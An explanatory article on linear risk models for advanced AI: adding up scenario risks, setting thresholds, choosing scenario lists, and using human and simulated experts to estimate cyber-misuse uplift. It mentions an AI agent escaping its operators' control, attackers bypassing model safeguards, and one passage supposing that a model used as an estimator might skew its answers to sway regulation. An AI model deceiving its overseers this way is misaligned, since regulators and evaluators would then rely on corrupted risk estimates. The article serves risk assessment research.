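# Linear risk models for AI: adding up risk scenarios and setting thresholds

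## What a linear risk model is

A linear risk model estimates how dangerous a technology is by adding up the risks from separate scenarios in which it could cause harm. An analyst lists the scenarios, estimates how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, and treats the sum of the results as the total risk. The sum has no terms for scenarios that make one another worse.

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries developed most of the method in the second half of the twentieth century. In recent years researchers have tried to apply it to advanced AI, where the list of scenarios might include a cyberattack on a power grid, a pandemic from an engineered virus, or an AI agent that escapes its operators' control. The phrase "linear risk model" comes from a figure caption in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper on how much risk companies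 and regulators should accept from the most capable AI models.

### The basic terms

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard and applies it to AI. A hazard, by contrast, is a source of danger. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, although the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. Similarly, an AI model's skill at writing malicious code is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves.

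A risk scenario is a described path from a cause to a harm, specific enough for someone to estimate its likelihood and severity. An example is "A criminal gang uses an AI agent to lock a large hospital's records, and patients die because their treatment comes late", whereas "AI causes a cyber disaster" is too vague. A type of risk is a group of scenarios that share a kind of harm or an origin, such as all scenarios in which people die from a biological attack.

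Much of the harm that AI might do already happens without it. For example, criminals attacked hospital computers long before language models could write code. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system in question, and marginal risk, also called uplift, is the increase that the system causes. If attacks on hospitals would kill 10 people a year without the system and 11 with it, the marginal risk is one death a year. For a scenario in which the system escapes control, the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk.

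Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The choice of baseline is less clear. A company could compare its new model with a world that has no AI or one that already has its competitors' models. Including the models that competitors will probably release next is even riskier, because each company could then excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from the others.

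A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or a regulator will accept, such as "no more than 10 expected deaths a year from AI-assisted biological attacks". A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which its developer must take additional safety measures. For instance, a developer's rule might require stronger safeguards before the release of any model that can guide a novice through producing a known toxin, without specifying a probability or a number of deaths.

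Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because developers can test a model's abilities far more easily than they can estimate the harm that will follow from them. But Touzet and colleagues stress that a test score is an input to a risk estimate, not a substitute for one. Koessler and colleagues want to connect capability thresholds to risk thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much harm is acceptable, then work back through the scenarios to find the level of ability at which a model would exceed that limit.

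### The figure behind the phrase

The linear risk model takes its name from a figure by Koessler and colleagues captioned "Representation of a linear risk model consisting of many risk scenarios". The figure lays out an AI model's abilities (such as cyber, biological and persuasive abilities), risk factors, and harms. In their worked example, a terrorist group steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), then conceives, develops and deploys a biological weapon that kills people. They label a single path of this kind a "risk scenario" and a group of such paths a "type of risk". The diagram contains no probabilities or arithmetic.

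Koessler and colleagues use the figure to support a point about risk thresholds. Anyone who sets a threshold has to say which scenarios it covers. It might cover all deaths, or only deaths from biological attacks, with further thresholds for chemical attacks and for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They argue that a threshold should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers, because a narrow type of risk makes up a smaller fraction of the total. Their example is rocket launches in the United States, where one combined limit replaced three separate ones and was about equal to their sum. This reasoning works only if the separate risks add up to the total, and the figure does not show that sum.

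### The sum, with an example

Write pᵢ for the yearly probability of scenario i and hᵢ for the harm it would do. The product of the two is the scenario's expected harm per year, and this is its contribution. The total risk R is the sum of the contributions:

R = Σᵢ pᵢ × hᵢ = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

If the analyst counts harm in deaths, R is in expected deaths per year. Engineers often count damage in money instead, so R is an amount of money per year, as in *Definition of Risk*, a page from a TU Delft textbook. The model is linear in the usual mathematical sense, so raising one contribution by 2 raises the total by 2, whatever the other contributions are.

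The following table applies the formula to an imaginary AI system, using invented numbers. The "Everything else" row is a residual entry for all unlisted scenarios.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths if it happens | Contribution (expected deaths per year) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cyberattack | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Grid attack | 0.01 | 300 | 3 | 15% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 50% |
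| Loss of control | 0.00001 | 500,000 | 5 | 25% |
| Everything else | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 5% |
| Total | | | 20 | 100% |

The two rarest scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, together make up 75% of the total. The hospital attack, the most likely event in the table, contributes 5%.

The total of 20 is an average over a very large number of imaginary years, and it describes any single year poorly. In about 93 years out of 100, nothing on the list happens and nobody dies. A pandemic or a loss of control happens once in 50,000 years on average and kills at least half a million people. These two entries make up three quarters of the total, and no realistic record of past years could confirm or refute them. Errors in them also change the total most. If the true probability of the pandemic were 1 in 10,000, the total would rise from 20 to 110, whereas doubling the probability of the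 hospital attack would raise it only to 21.

### Where the sum comes from

Kaplan and Garrick would have accepted the first three columns of this table and objected to the total. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a triplet for each scenario, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

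R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here s is the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. R now stands for the entire list, whereas in the formula for the sum it stood for a single number. Kaplan and Garrick required the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears in two of them. They also added an "other" category, from which the "Everything else" row in the table derives.

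Kaplan and Garrick drew a curve from the set of scenarios by sorting them by severity and, for each level of damage, adding up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. For the five invented scenarios, the annual chance is about 7% for 20 or more deaths, 2% for 100 or more, 1% for 300 or more, and 1 in 50,000 for half a million or more. The sum of probability times harm is only the mean of this curve. Kaplan and Garrick found the popular definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. A system that killed exactly 20 people every year would score 20, the same as the system in the table, although it could never start a pandemic.

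They considered even the curve insufficient, because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities. They asked for a family of curves that shows how confident the analyst is at each level of damage.

A single number still lets analysts rank two technologies when their risk curves cross and neither is plainly riskier, and a company needs one to compare its total risk with a limit on expected deaths. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that analysts can reduce the curves to numbers, but warned that this loses a great deal of information. Analysts can keep much of it by publishing the table next to the total, so that readers can see that 15 of the 20 expected deaths come from two very unlikely events.

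The best-known risk curves at the time came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an assessment of American nuclear power plants directed by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. It took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. Like AI analysts, Rasmussen's team had to estimate risk without accident records to measure it from, because none of the about 50 commercial plants in operation had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity.

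They examined a very large number of ways a reactor core might melt and radioactivity might escape, and identified the ones that determined the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tools they used. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a loss of cooling water, and follows it forward through the success or failure of each safety system. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. In a later history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, the name engineers now give this procedure.

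For 100 plants, Rasmussen's team estimated an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, against 1 in 4,000 for a motor vehicle accident. They declined to judge whether the nuclear risk was acceptable and left that to a broader part of society. They gave margins of error of a factor of 5 in either direction on the probabilities and a factor of 4 on the number of deaths. A review committee later criticized the curves mainly for their uncertainty, and Kaplan and Garrick cite this criticism when they argue for families of curves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) gave several measures of risk in its report on severe accidents at five plants, and still used a single number for "overall risk", the product of accident frequencies and consequences.

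### Two meanings of "linear"

"Linear" can also describe the structure within a scenario. A scenario is linear in this sense if its events follow one another in a single line, from theft to design to production to release, and no later event affects an earlier one. Koessler and colleagues don't define the word in their caption. They may have meant this sense, because elsewhere in the paper they mention "causal maps" as a tool for depicting non-linear relationships between risk factors. But their argument about limits depends on the other sense, in which the risks from separate scenarios are added up.

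A risk model can have either property without the other. In the hospital attack, for example, defenders notice the intruders and shut them out, the intruders change tactics, and the defenders respond again. Jackson and colleagues note that a contest like this can go on for weeks within one attack, and that a standard Bayesian network (a diagram that links the probabilities of events with one-way arrows) cannot represent such a loop without extensions. An analyst could instead simulate the contest, which would still produce one probability and one number of deaths, perhaps 0.05 and 20. The analyst would add their product to the other four contributions as before, so the total would still be a plain sum despite the feedback within the scenario.

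Suppose that the grid attack and the hospital attack each run straight from cause to harm, with no feedback, but hit the same city in the same week. The hospital loses its computers and its power at the same time, and more patients die than the two attacks would have killed separately. The total must include an extra term for the combination, so the model is no longer additive, even though neither chain has feedback.

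Every step in a chain has to succeed before anyone comes to harm, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. Small improvements in an AI model can therefore have a large effect on the total, even though the total is a sum across scenarios. If a new version doubled the chance of success at three steps of the engineered pandemic, that scenario would become eight times as likely. Its contribution would rise from 10 to 80 expected deaths a year, and the total from 20 to 90.

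## Choosing the list of scenarios

The risks of the listed scenarios add up to the total risk only if every possible harmful event belongs to exactly one scenario, a division mathematicians call a partition. The total is too high if two scenarios cover the same event, because the analyst counts its harm twice, and too low if the list leaves an event out.

Both errors are easy to make with the five invented scenarios above, which add up to 20 expected deaths a year. Suppose an AI agent escapes its operators' control, then designs and releases a virus. This event fits both "Engineered pandemic" and "Loss of control". For two overlapping entries A and B, the combined risk is

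R(A or B) = R(A) + R(B) − R(A and B)

where the last term is the expected harm from events that fit both. If the escaped agent's virus accounts for 2 expected deaths a year and the analyst included them in both rows, the two rows together contribute 10 + 5 − 2 = 13, and the true total is 18. The analyst can subtract the 2 or rewrite the entries, for instance by limiting the pandemic entry to viruses that people release. Unlike the simultaneous grid and hospital attacks, which are two events that make each other worse, the escaped agent's virus is one event with two names.

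Gaps are harder to notice than overlaps. An analyst who lists only the kinds of attack that have happened before might include only the hospital and grid attacks. The total would then be 4 instead of 20, and the arithmetic would still look correct. A list with both errors can still produce a plausible total, because overlaps raise it and gaps lower it.

### From 560 combinations to nine

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published a procedure for choosing scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks by people using AI.

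They classify each attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). They use existing categories where they can, so that other analysts can repeat the exercise. The actors come from the research organization RAND's five-level scale, which runs from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the most capable states). The targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as healthcare and energy. The vectors come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and include phishing and malware.

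Combining the three gives 560 possibilities. Murray and colleagues don't show the multiplication, but five levels of actor, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven types of attack would produce that number.

If the categories were complete and didn't overlap, these 560 cells would form a partition of all cyberattacks, and an analyst could add up their risks. But the categories do overlap, since a phishing email that installs malware fits two vectors. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues point out that phishing is only one step in an attack. They worked with cybersecurity experts to describe whole attacks more fully, such as ransomware that locks a company's files until the company pays.

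The analysts then narrow the list by favoring combinations that historical data show to be common and dropping implausible ones, such as an amateur's attack on a well-guarded defense target. Next they look for scenarios where a model's abilities matter most, where AI lets attackers work faster or on a larger scale, or that would have been impossible without AI. In the cyber study they also removed scenarios that closely resembled one another.

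Nine scenarios remained:

- phishing by amateurs
- data theft with purchased passwords
- brokers who steal passwords and sell them
- attacks that overload websites
- ransomware against small companies
- ransomware against large companies
- sabotage of small infrastructure facilities
- sabotage of large infrastructure facilities
- espionage by states

The matched pairs of small and large targets allow the analysts to examine whether AI helps attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

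These rules make sense for deciding what to study in detail, but they can remove real harm from a sum. A modeler may treat ransomware attacks on a bank and on an insurer as near-duplicates, but both cost money. Many negligible contributions can also add up to a large one. If an analyst discarded 500 combinations that each added $2 million a year in damage, the total would be $1 billion a year too low.

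Dropping implausible combinations loses little accuracy as long as they stay implausible. But AI might make some of them plausible, for example by allowing an amateur to attack an industrial plant. Murray and colleagues discuss a scenario in which amateurs target the control systems of a uranium processing facility. The number of such attackers and the number of attempts would both be zero in the baseline, so an analyst has to choose absolute numbers instead of multiplying the baseline figures by some factor.

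The preference for historically common attacks is a larger problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report that experts suggested scenarios the procedure might miss, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with an AI worm. They believe the bias may be justified over the next 12 months because novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. That assumption is reasonable for a year of financial losses from cybercrime, but poor for a list like the five-scenario example, where most of the total comes from the engineered pandemic and the loss of control, neither of which has a precedent.

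### A sample or a partition

The nine scenarios are a sample of AI-assisted cyberattacks, so their sum leaves out the risk from the rest, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to cover a good proportion of common and damaging attacks, but often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it accurately. Covering much more of cyber risk with the same accuracy would take many more models.

One of the nine also shows how hard it is to keep entries separate. A broker who steals passwords does limited direct damage, mostly the cost of cleaning malware off the victim's computers. The damage is much greater when a buyer uses the passwords in another attack. To include that damage, Murray and colleagues assumed that buyers use the passwords for ransomware and roughly estimated the cost. An analyst who added this estimate to one for all ransomware would count twice any attack that began with a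 purchased password. Murray and colleagues concede that this branching into later attacks conflicts with the idea of cutting cyber risk into "neat slices", and suggest that future work could link the broker's model to models of those attacks.

A sample can still yield an estimate of the total if each scenario has a weight that reflects how much it stands for:

R ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the contribution of a modeled scenario and wᵢ is its weight. If an analyst had picked nine of the 560 combinations at random, each would represent about 62 of them, and a weight of 62 would be correct on average. But the SaferAI team deliberately looked for common and damaging attacks, so multiplying their contributions by 62 would probably greatly exaggerate the total.

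The weight should instead be the expected harm of the whole category divided by the expected harm of the scenario that represents it. If ransomware costs small companies $300 million a year, and $100 million of that comes from the route in the model, the weight is 3. Murray and colleagues describe a similar idea in their discussion of risk thresholds, where the first step is to work out how a modeled scenario relates to the broader category.

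A correct weight can become outdated when AI changes the attacks. Suppose AI doubles the damage from the modeled route, from $100 million to $200 million, but triples the damage from all other routes, from $200 million to $600 million. The category's total damage rises by $500 million, from $300 million to $800 million. An analyst who still uses a weight of 3 would estimate a total of $600 million, an increase of only $300 million. For an engineered pandemic or a loss of control, there are no past losses from which to calculate a weight.

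### Searching for missing scenarios

The SaferAI procedure starts from attacks. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system itself and search for ways it could do harm. They sort its characteristics and surroundings into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
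- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer harm

These categories have four more levels of detail below them, down to individual hazards. The lowest levels contain examples, and assessors add hazards specific to the system they are assessing. They can draw on databases of AI incidents, experts, or catalogs from other fields, such as a list of hackers' techniques.

Assessors use three techniques to find scenarios. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor imagines one characteristic at the highest plausible level for the system, holds everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. In competence-incompetence analysis, the assessor looks for harm from things the system does well and from things it does badly. In the third technique, the assessor looks for harm from combinations of characteristics. For example, a system that reasons well, knows a lot about cybersecurity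 and has privileged access to a network could plan an attack that would be impossible if any one of these were missing.

Applying the second technique to the five-scenario example exposes a gap. All four named scenarios involve an AI system that is good at something dangerous. None covers deaths from plain error, such as when a medical assistant recommends the wrong dose. Those deaths would have to fit under "Everything else", which contributes only 1 expected death a year.

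Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm, and they describe their method as structured sampling. They accept less detail on each path to harm in return for broader coverage. They also let categories overlap on purpose, because real risks cross category boundaries and an assessor who approaches the same danger from two directions is less likely to miss it.

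Overlapping categories help analysts find scenarios, but some risks would be counted twice in the total. An analyst could search with overlapping categories and then assign each scenario to a single entry before adding up the risks. The amount of work may be a bigger problem. Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

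Without a systematic search, the list depends heavily on who writes it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews earlier overviews of catastrophic AI risk and finds their coverage and categories fairly subjective. One overview divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. These categories may be useful for discussion, but a race between companies could cause a rogue AI, so an analyst who added up the categories could easily count the same catastrophe twice. Chin's own list has six risks, and three were included because leading AI companies typically test for the relevant capabilities. Choosing risks this way makes the list less likely to include a danger that nobody has a test for.

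### The residual scenario

The entry "Everything else" makes the list complete by definition, but the analyst has to estimate the risk from events that nobody has described.

Where incidents are frequent, records can help estimate how often a new kind will occur. Suppose 200 serious cyber incidents fall into 30 kinds, and 6 of these kinds have occurred only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%. But this estimate doesn't account for how much harm each incident does, and one unprecedented pandemic could do more harm than all 200 incidents combined.

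Alternatively, experts can judge what fraction f of the total risk the list has missed. If the listed scenarios contribute L, the total is

R = L / (1 − f)

The four named scenarios in the example contribute 19. If the list misses 5% of the risk, the total is 20. If it misses 20%, the total is about 24, and if it misses half, the total is 38. The total therefore depends heavily on the fraction of risk the list misses, and experts have little evidence about that fraction.

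The same problem exists inside each scenario. An attacker might enter a network through a phishing email or a software flaw, and the analyst may not have thought of every other way in. Engineers can represent the unlisted ways with a "leak" term λ. If the listed routes succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and all routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

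With p₁ = 10%, p₂ = 20% and no leak, P is 28%. A leak of 5% raises P to 31.6%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, so their estimates exclude any risk from routes that nobody listed.

Models that leave out the residual tend to underestimate total risk. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many current methods may essentially give lower bounds on risk. They add that nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established classifications. Full coverage is harder still for loss of control, which has no historical cases.

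Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound adequate for finding the main paths to harm or comparing safety measures, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe. If the listed scenarios alone contribute 19 expected deaths a year, the system exceeds a limit of 15. It may or may not meet a limit of 25, because the missing scenarios might contribute more than 6.

Even this reasoning holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high and the missing contributions are not negative. The second condition always holds for total risk, since a scenario cannot cause fewer than zero deaths, but it might not hold for marginal risk, because AI also helps defenders. For example, an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software could prevent attacks that would have happened without it. Murray and colleagues leave improvements in defense out of their first models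 because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If they are wrong, their estimates of marginal risk could be too high rather than too low.

An analyst can avoid gaps by starting with a total probability and dividing it among scenarios. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used this approach in *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021). They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The 75 researchers who responded considered the scenarios roughly equally likely on average, but individuals favored different ones.

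Shares like these cover all of the risk, because they have to add up to 100%. But they don't measure how likely the catastrophe is, so an analyst has to multiply them by a separate estimate of the total risk to get each scenario's contribution. Averaging the shares also hides disagreement. If half the experts put all the risk on misuse and the other half put it all on war, each scenario would receive 50%, a division that none of them believes. And the survey is from 2021, when most of the AI systems that analysts now worry about didn't exist.

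### How the list affects people's judgments

An "other" category should be larger when the rest of the list leaves more out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found that people barely make this adjustment. They showed participants a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason would cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

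Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to these causes, so the second group should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". It put only 14% there and assigned most of the missing share to the branches still shown. A third group, whose diagram lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7% in that category when the figure should have been about 61%. Experienced mechanics also put too little there.

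An analyst who made an error of this size could miss most of the risk. The group that put 14% in the catch-all category instead of 46.8% gave it about 30% of its proper size. If the list named only the hospital attack and the grid attack, an analyst who made the same error would enter about 5 expected deaths a year for "Everything else" instead of 16, and the total would be about 9 instead of 20. A car that won't start is a much more familiar problem than an AI catastrophe, so there is little reason to expect AI experts to do better.

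Naming more scenarios makes the list more complete, but it can also push the total too high. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. When the question split natural causes into parts, they gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. The effect was larger for unnatural causes, which the students put at 32% as a whole, but at 53% in total when the question split them into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes.

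The estimates for the six parts added up to 126%. Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that a more detailed description reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones it names more vivid. Remembering a real possibility can improve an estimate, so a higher figure after splitting isn't always wrong. But every death is either natural or unnatural, and the six parts are separate causes, so their probabilities should add up to 100%.

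Risk scenarios lack this safeguard, because expected deaths have no fixed sum. Suppose an analyst splits the engineered pandemic into attacks by states, terrorist groups and individuals. If the judged probabilities grew by the same proportion as the students' estimates for natural causes, the pandemic's contribution would rise from 10 to about 12.6. If they grew by the same proportion as the estimates for unnatural causes, it would rise to about 16.6, and the total would rise from 20 to 26.6, although the risk itself had not changed. The analyst could detect this by asking one group of experts about the pandemic as a whole and another about its three parts, then comparing the answers before adding either to the total.

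## Estimating what one scenario contributes

A linear risk model adds up the risks from different scenarios, and it calculates each scenario's risk by multiplying the probabilities of the attack's steps by other factors.

Murray and colleagues split the contribution of an attack scenario into four factors: the number of attackers (N), the number of attempts each makes per year (A), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P), and the harm from each success (H).

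c = N × A × P × H

The first three factors together give the expected number of successful attacks per year. This number replaces the yearly probability in the earlier formula, which suits events that happen at most once a year. The following table uses invented numbers for one kind of cyberattack.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 60% |
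| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 25% |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $90 million | 350% |

Without AI, 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed each year. With AI, 36 of 2,400 succeed, and each success does 25% more damage. The baseline risk is $20 million a year and the marginal risk is $70 million. None of the four factors rises by more than 60%, but together they multiply the risk by 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 4.5.

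An analyst who studied each effect of AI separately would miss almost half of the marginal risk. On its own, having more attackers would add $10 million, more attempts $12 million, a higher success rate $10 million and greater harm $5 million, for a total of $37 million. The other $33 million arises only because the increases occur together, for instance when the additional attackers also have a better chance of success.

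This makes it hard to say how much of the increase each factor caused. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, the method is applied to their logarithms, which add. A factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In the example, attempts per attacker account for 31% of the rise, the number of attackers and the success rate for 27% each, and harm for 15%.

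### Breaking an attack into steps

The probability of success is usually the most complicated factor, so Murray and colleagues divide it further. In the cyber study they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts hackers' methods under 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or stealing data. Suppose the attack in the table has four steps. Without AI, attackers have a 20% chance of getting into the network. If each earlier step succeeds, they then have a 50% chance of gaining administrator rights, a 25% chance of spreading to other machines, and a 40% chance of locking the files. Multiplying the four gives a 1% probability of success. If AI raises the first chance to 25% and the third to 30%, the probability of success rises to 1.5%.

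Murray and colleagues include a step only if failing at it would stop the whole attack. They also try not to count the same obstacle twice. If an expert has already considered antivirus software when estimating the chance that malware runs, a separate step for evading defenses would lower the probability a second time. They often give preparation a probability of 100% and account for failed preparation as fewer attempts, because a gang that fails to prepare never launches the attack.

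At some steps, an attacker has several possible routes. If they can try more than one, the formula given earlier for independent routes gives the chance that at least one works. But sometimes they can use only one. A spy who wants to get data out of a building might hide it in ordinary network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but avoid trying both for fear of exposure. If the two routes succeed 10% and 20% of the time, a spy who can try both succeeds 28% of the time, while one who must choose succeeds at most 20% of the time.

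The risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or used a modified open model. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could include the probability that an attacker gets this access. If that probability were 50% in the example, the marginal risk would fall from $70 million to $35 million, and the total for the scenario would be $55 million.

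### The baseline without AI

The analysts estimate the baseline from crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, and an expert then reviews the numbers. This takes a lot of judgment, as the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies shows. In that scenario, gangs of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger criminal group, break in through a software flaw, steal the victim's data and lock its files.

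Murray and colleagues start with the renters, known as affiliates. They assume that three large ransomware groups have 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones have 50 each, or 700 in total. They assume about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, and that 40% of the gangs attack companies of the relevant size, which leaves 80. They also assume that 40% of those 80 both steal and lock data, which leaves 32. About 29% of ransomware attackers get in through a software flaw, so the final estimate is about 10 gangs.

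Even for a common crime, the baseline is very uncertain before the effect of AI is added. The most likely values are 10 gangs making about 200 attempts each a year, or 2,000 in total, but the 90% ranges are 1 to 40 gangs and 75 to 500 attempts per gang. The total would be 75 if both numbers were at the low end and 20,000 if both were at the high end. The analysts also found conflicting figures for how many gangs both steal and lock data, and chose 40% because it was the easiest to use.

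Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches mistakes. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three planted errors, and it can't reveal mistakes that the analysts and the reviewer share.

Another problem is that the baseline is meant to describe a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, but most of the data come from the two or three years before the study. As criminals use AI more, new crime statistics will include its effects. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on attacks without AI will become harder to find, and that researchers may have to measure uplift by giving volunteers a task with and without AI.

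### From test scores to risk

Nobody has directly measured how a given AI model changes each factor, so Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that measure what AI models can do. Experiments with volunteers would provide better evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. Benchmarks are cheap to run on every new model.

The analysts chose two of the two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks they considered. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In BountyBench, a model has to find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws, taken from programs that pay people to report them. The analysts ordered the tasks by difficulty and selected five from each benchmark. They then asked experts how likely a gang with access to an AI model would be to complete a certain step of the attack if a given task were the hardest the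 model could reliably solve.

The experts' answers give five points on a curve from ability to risk, and the analysts fill in the values between them. When a new model comes out, they can look up its score and read off a risk estimate without consulting the experts again. But the curve assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. Real models often fail some tasks that are easier than ones they solve, so the analysts have to approximate.

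The two benchmarks also fit some kinds of attack poorly. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, yet one of the nine scenarios is phishing by amateurs, so the experts have to infer how well a model writes fraudulent emails from how well it solves hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues list the lack of suitable benchmarks as a limitation.

A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly every task. Murray and colleagues took their "state of the art" scores in October 2025, when the best results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Cybench scores had risen quickly since May 2024, when GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks. The study's scores are now a year old, so its estimates for "current" AI describe late 2025, and estimates for newer models require new scores. Once models can solve the hardest task on the curve, the method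 gives them all the same risk estimate, however much they differ. Murray and colleagues call this level "saturation", the highest level of ability for which the experts gave estimates.

### Human and simulated experts

The analysts collect the estimates using the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the analysts combine the revised answers. The private rounds make it harder for one confident speaker to decide the outcome.

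Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. It has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. The process takes weeks or months.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. For quantities, the disagreement grew as the AI tasks became harder. Some experts also seemed careless or tired. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

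Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the rest. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had the model answer as each one. A human expert then checked all the resulting uplift estimates for implausible values.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the factors multiply, so the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model than from a less capable one, which makes no sense if the more capable model can do everything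 the other can.

Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts are closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' estimates of uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points across benchmarks, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because five sets of estimates from one model aren't independent.

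Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A future model might recognize that its answers will affect how people regulate AI, and skew them for that reason. Simulated experts seem useful for identifying which factors deserve attention, but the comparison with human experts gives little reason to rely on them to estimate how much a scenario contributes.

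### Combining the estimates

The analysts now have a range for every factor and need a range for the product. They use Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing values at random many times and recording the results. For each draw, the computer picks one expert, takes a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It uses one expert per draw because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is likely to be pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts within a draw would let high and low estimates partly cancel out and make the final range too narrow.

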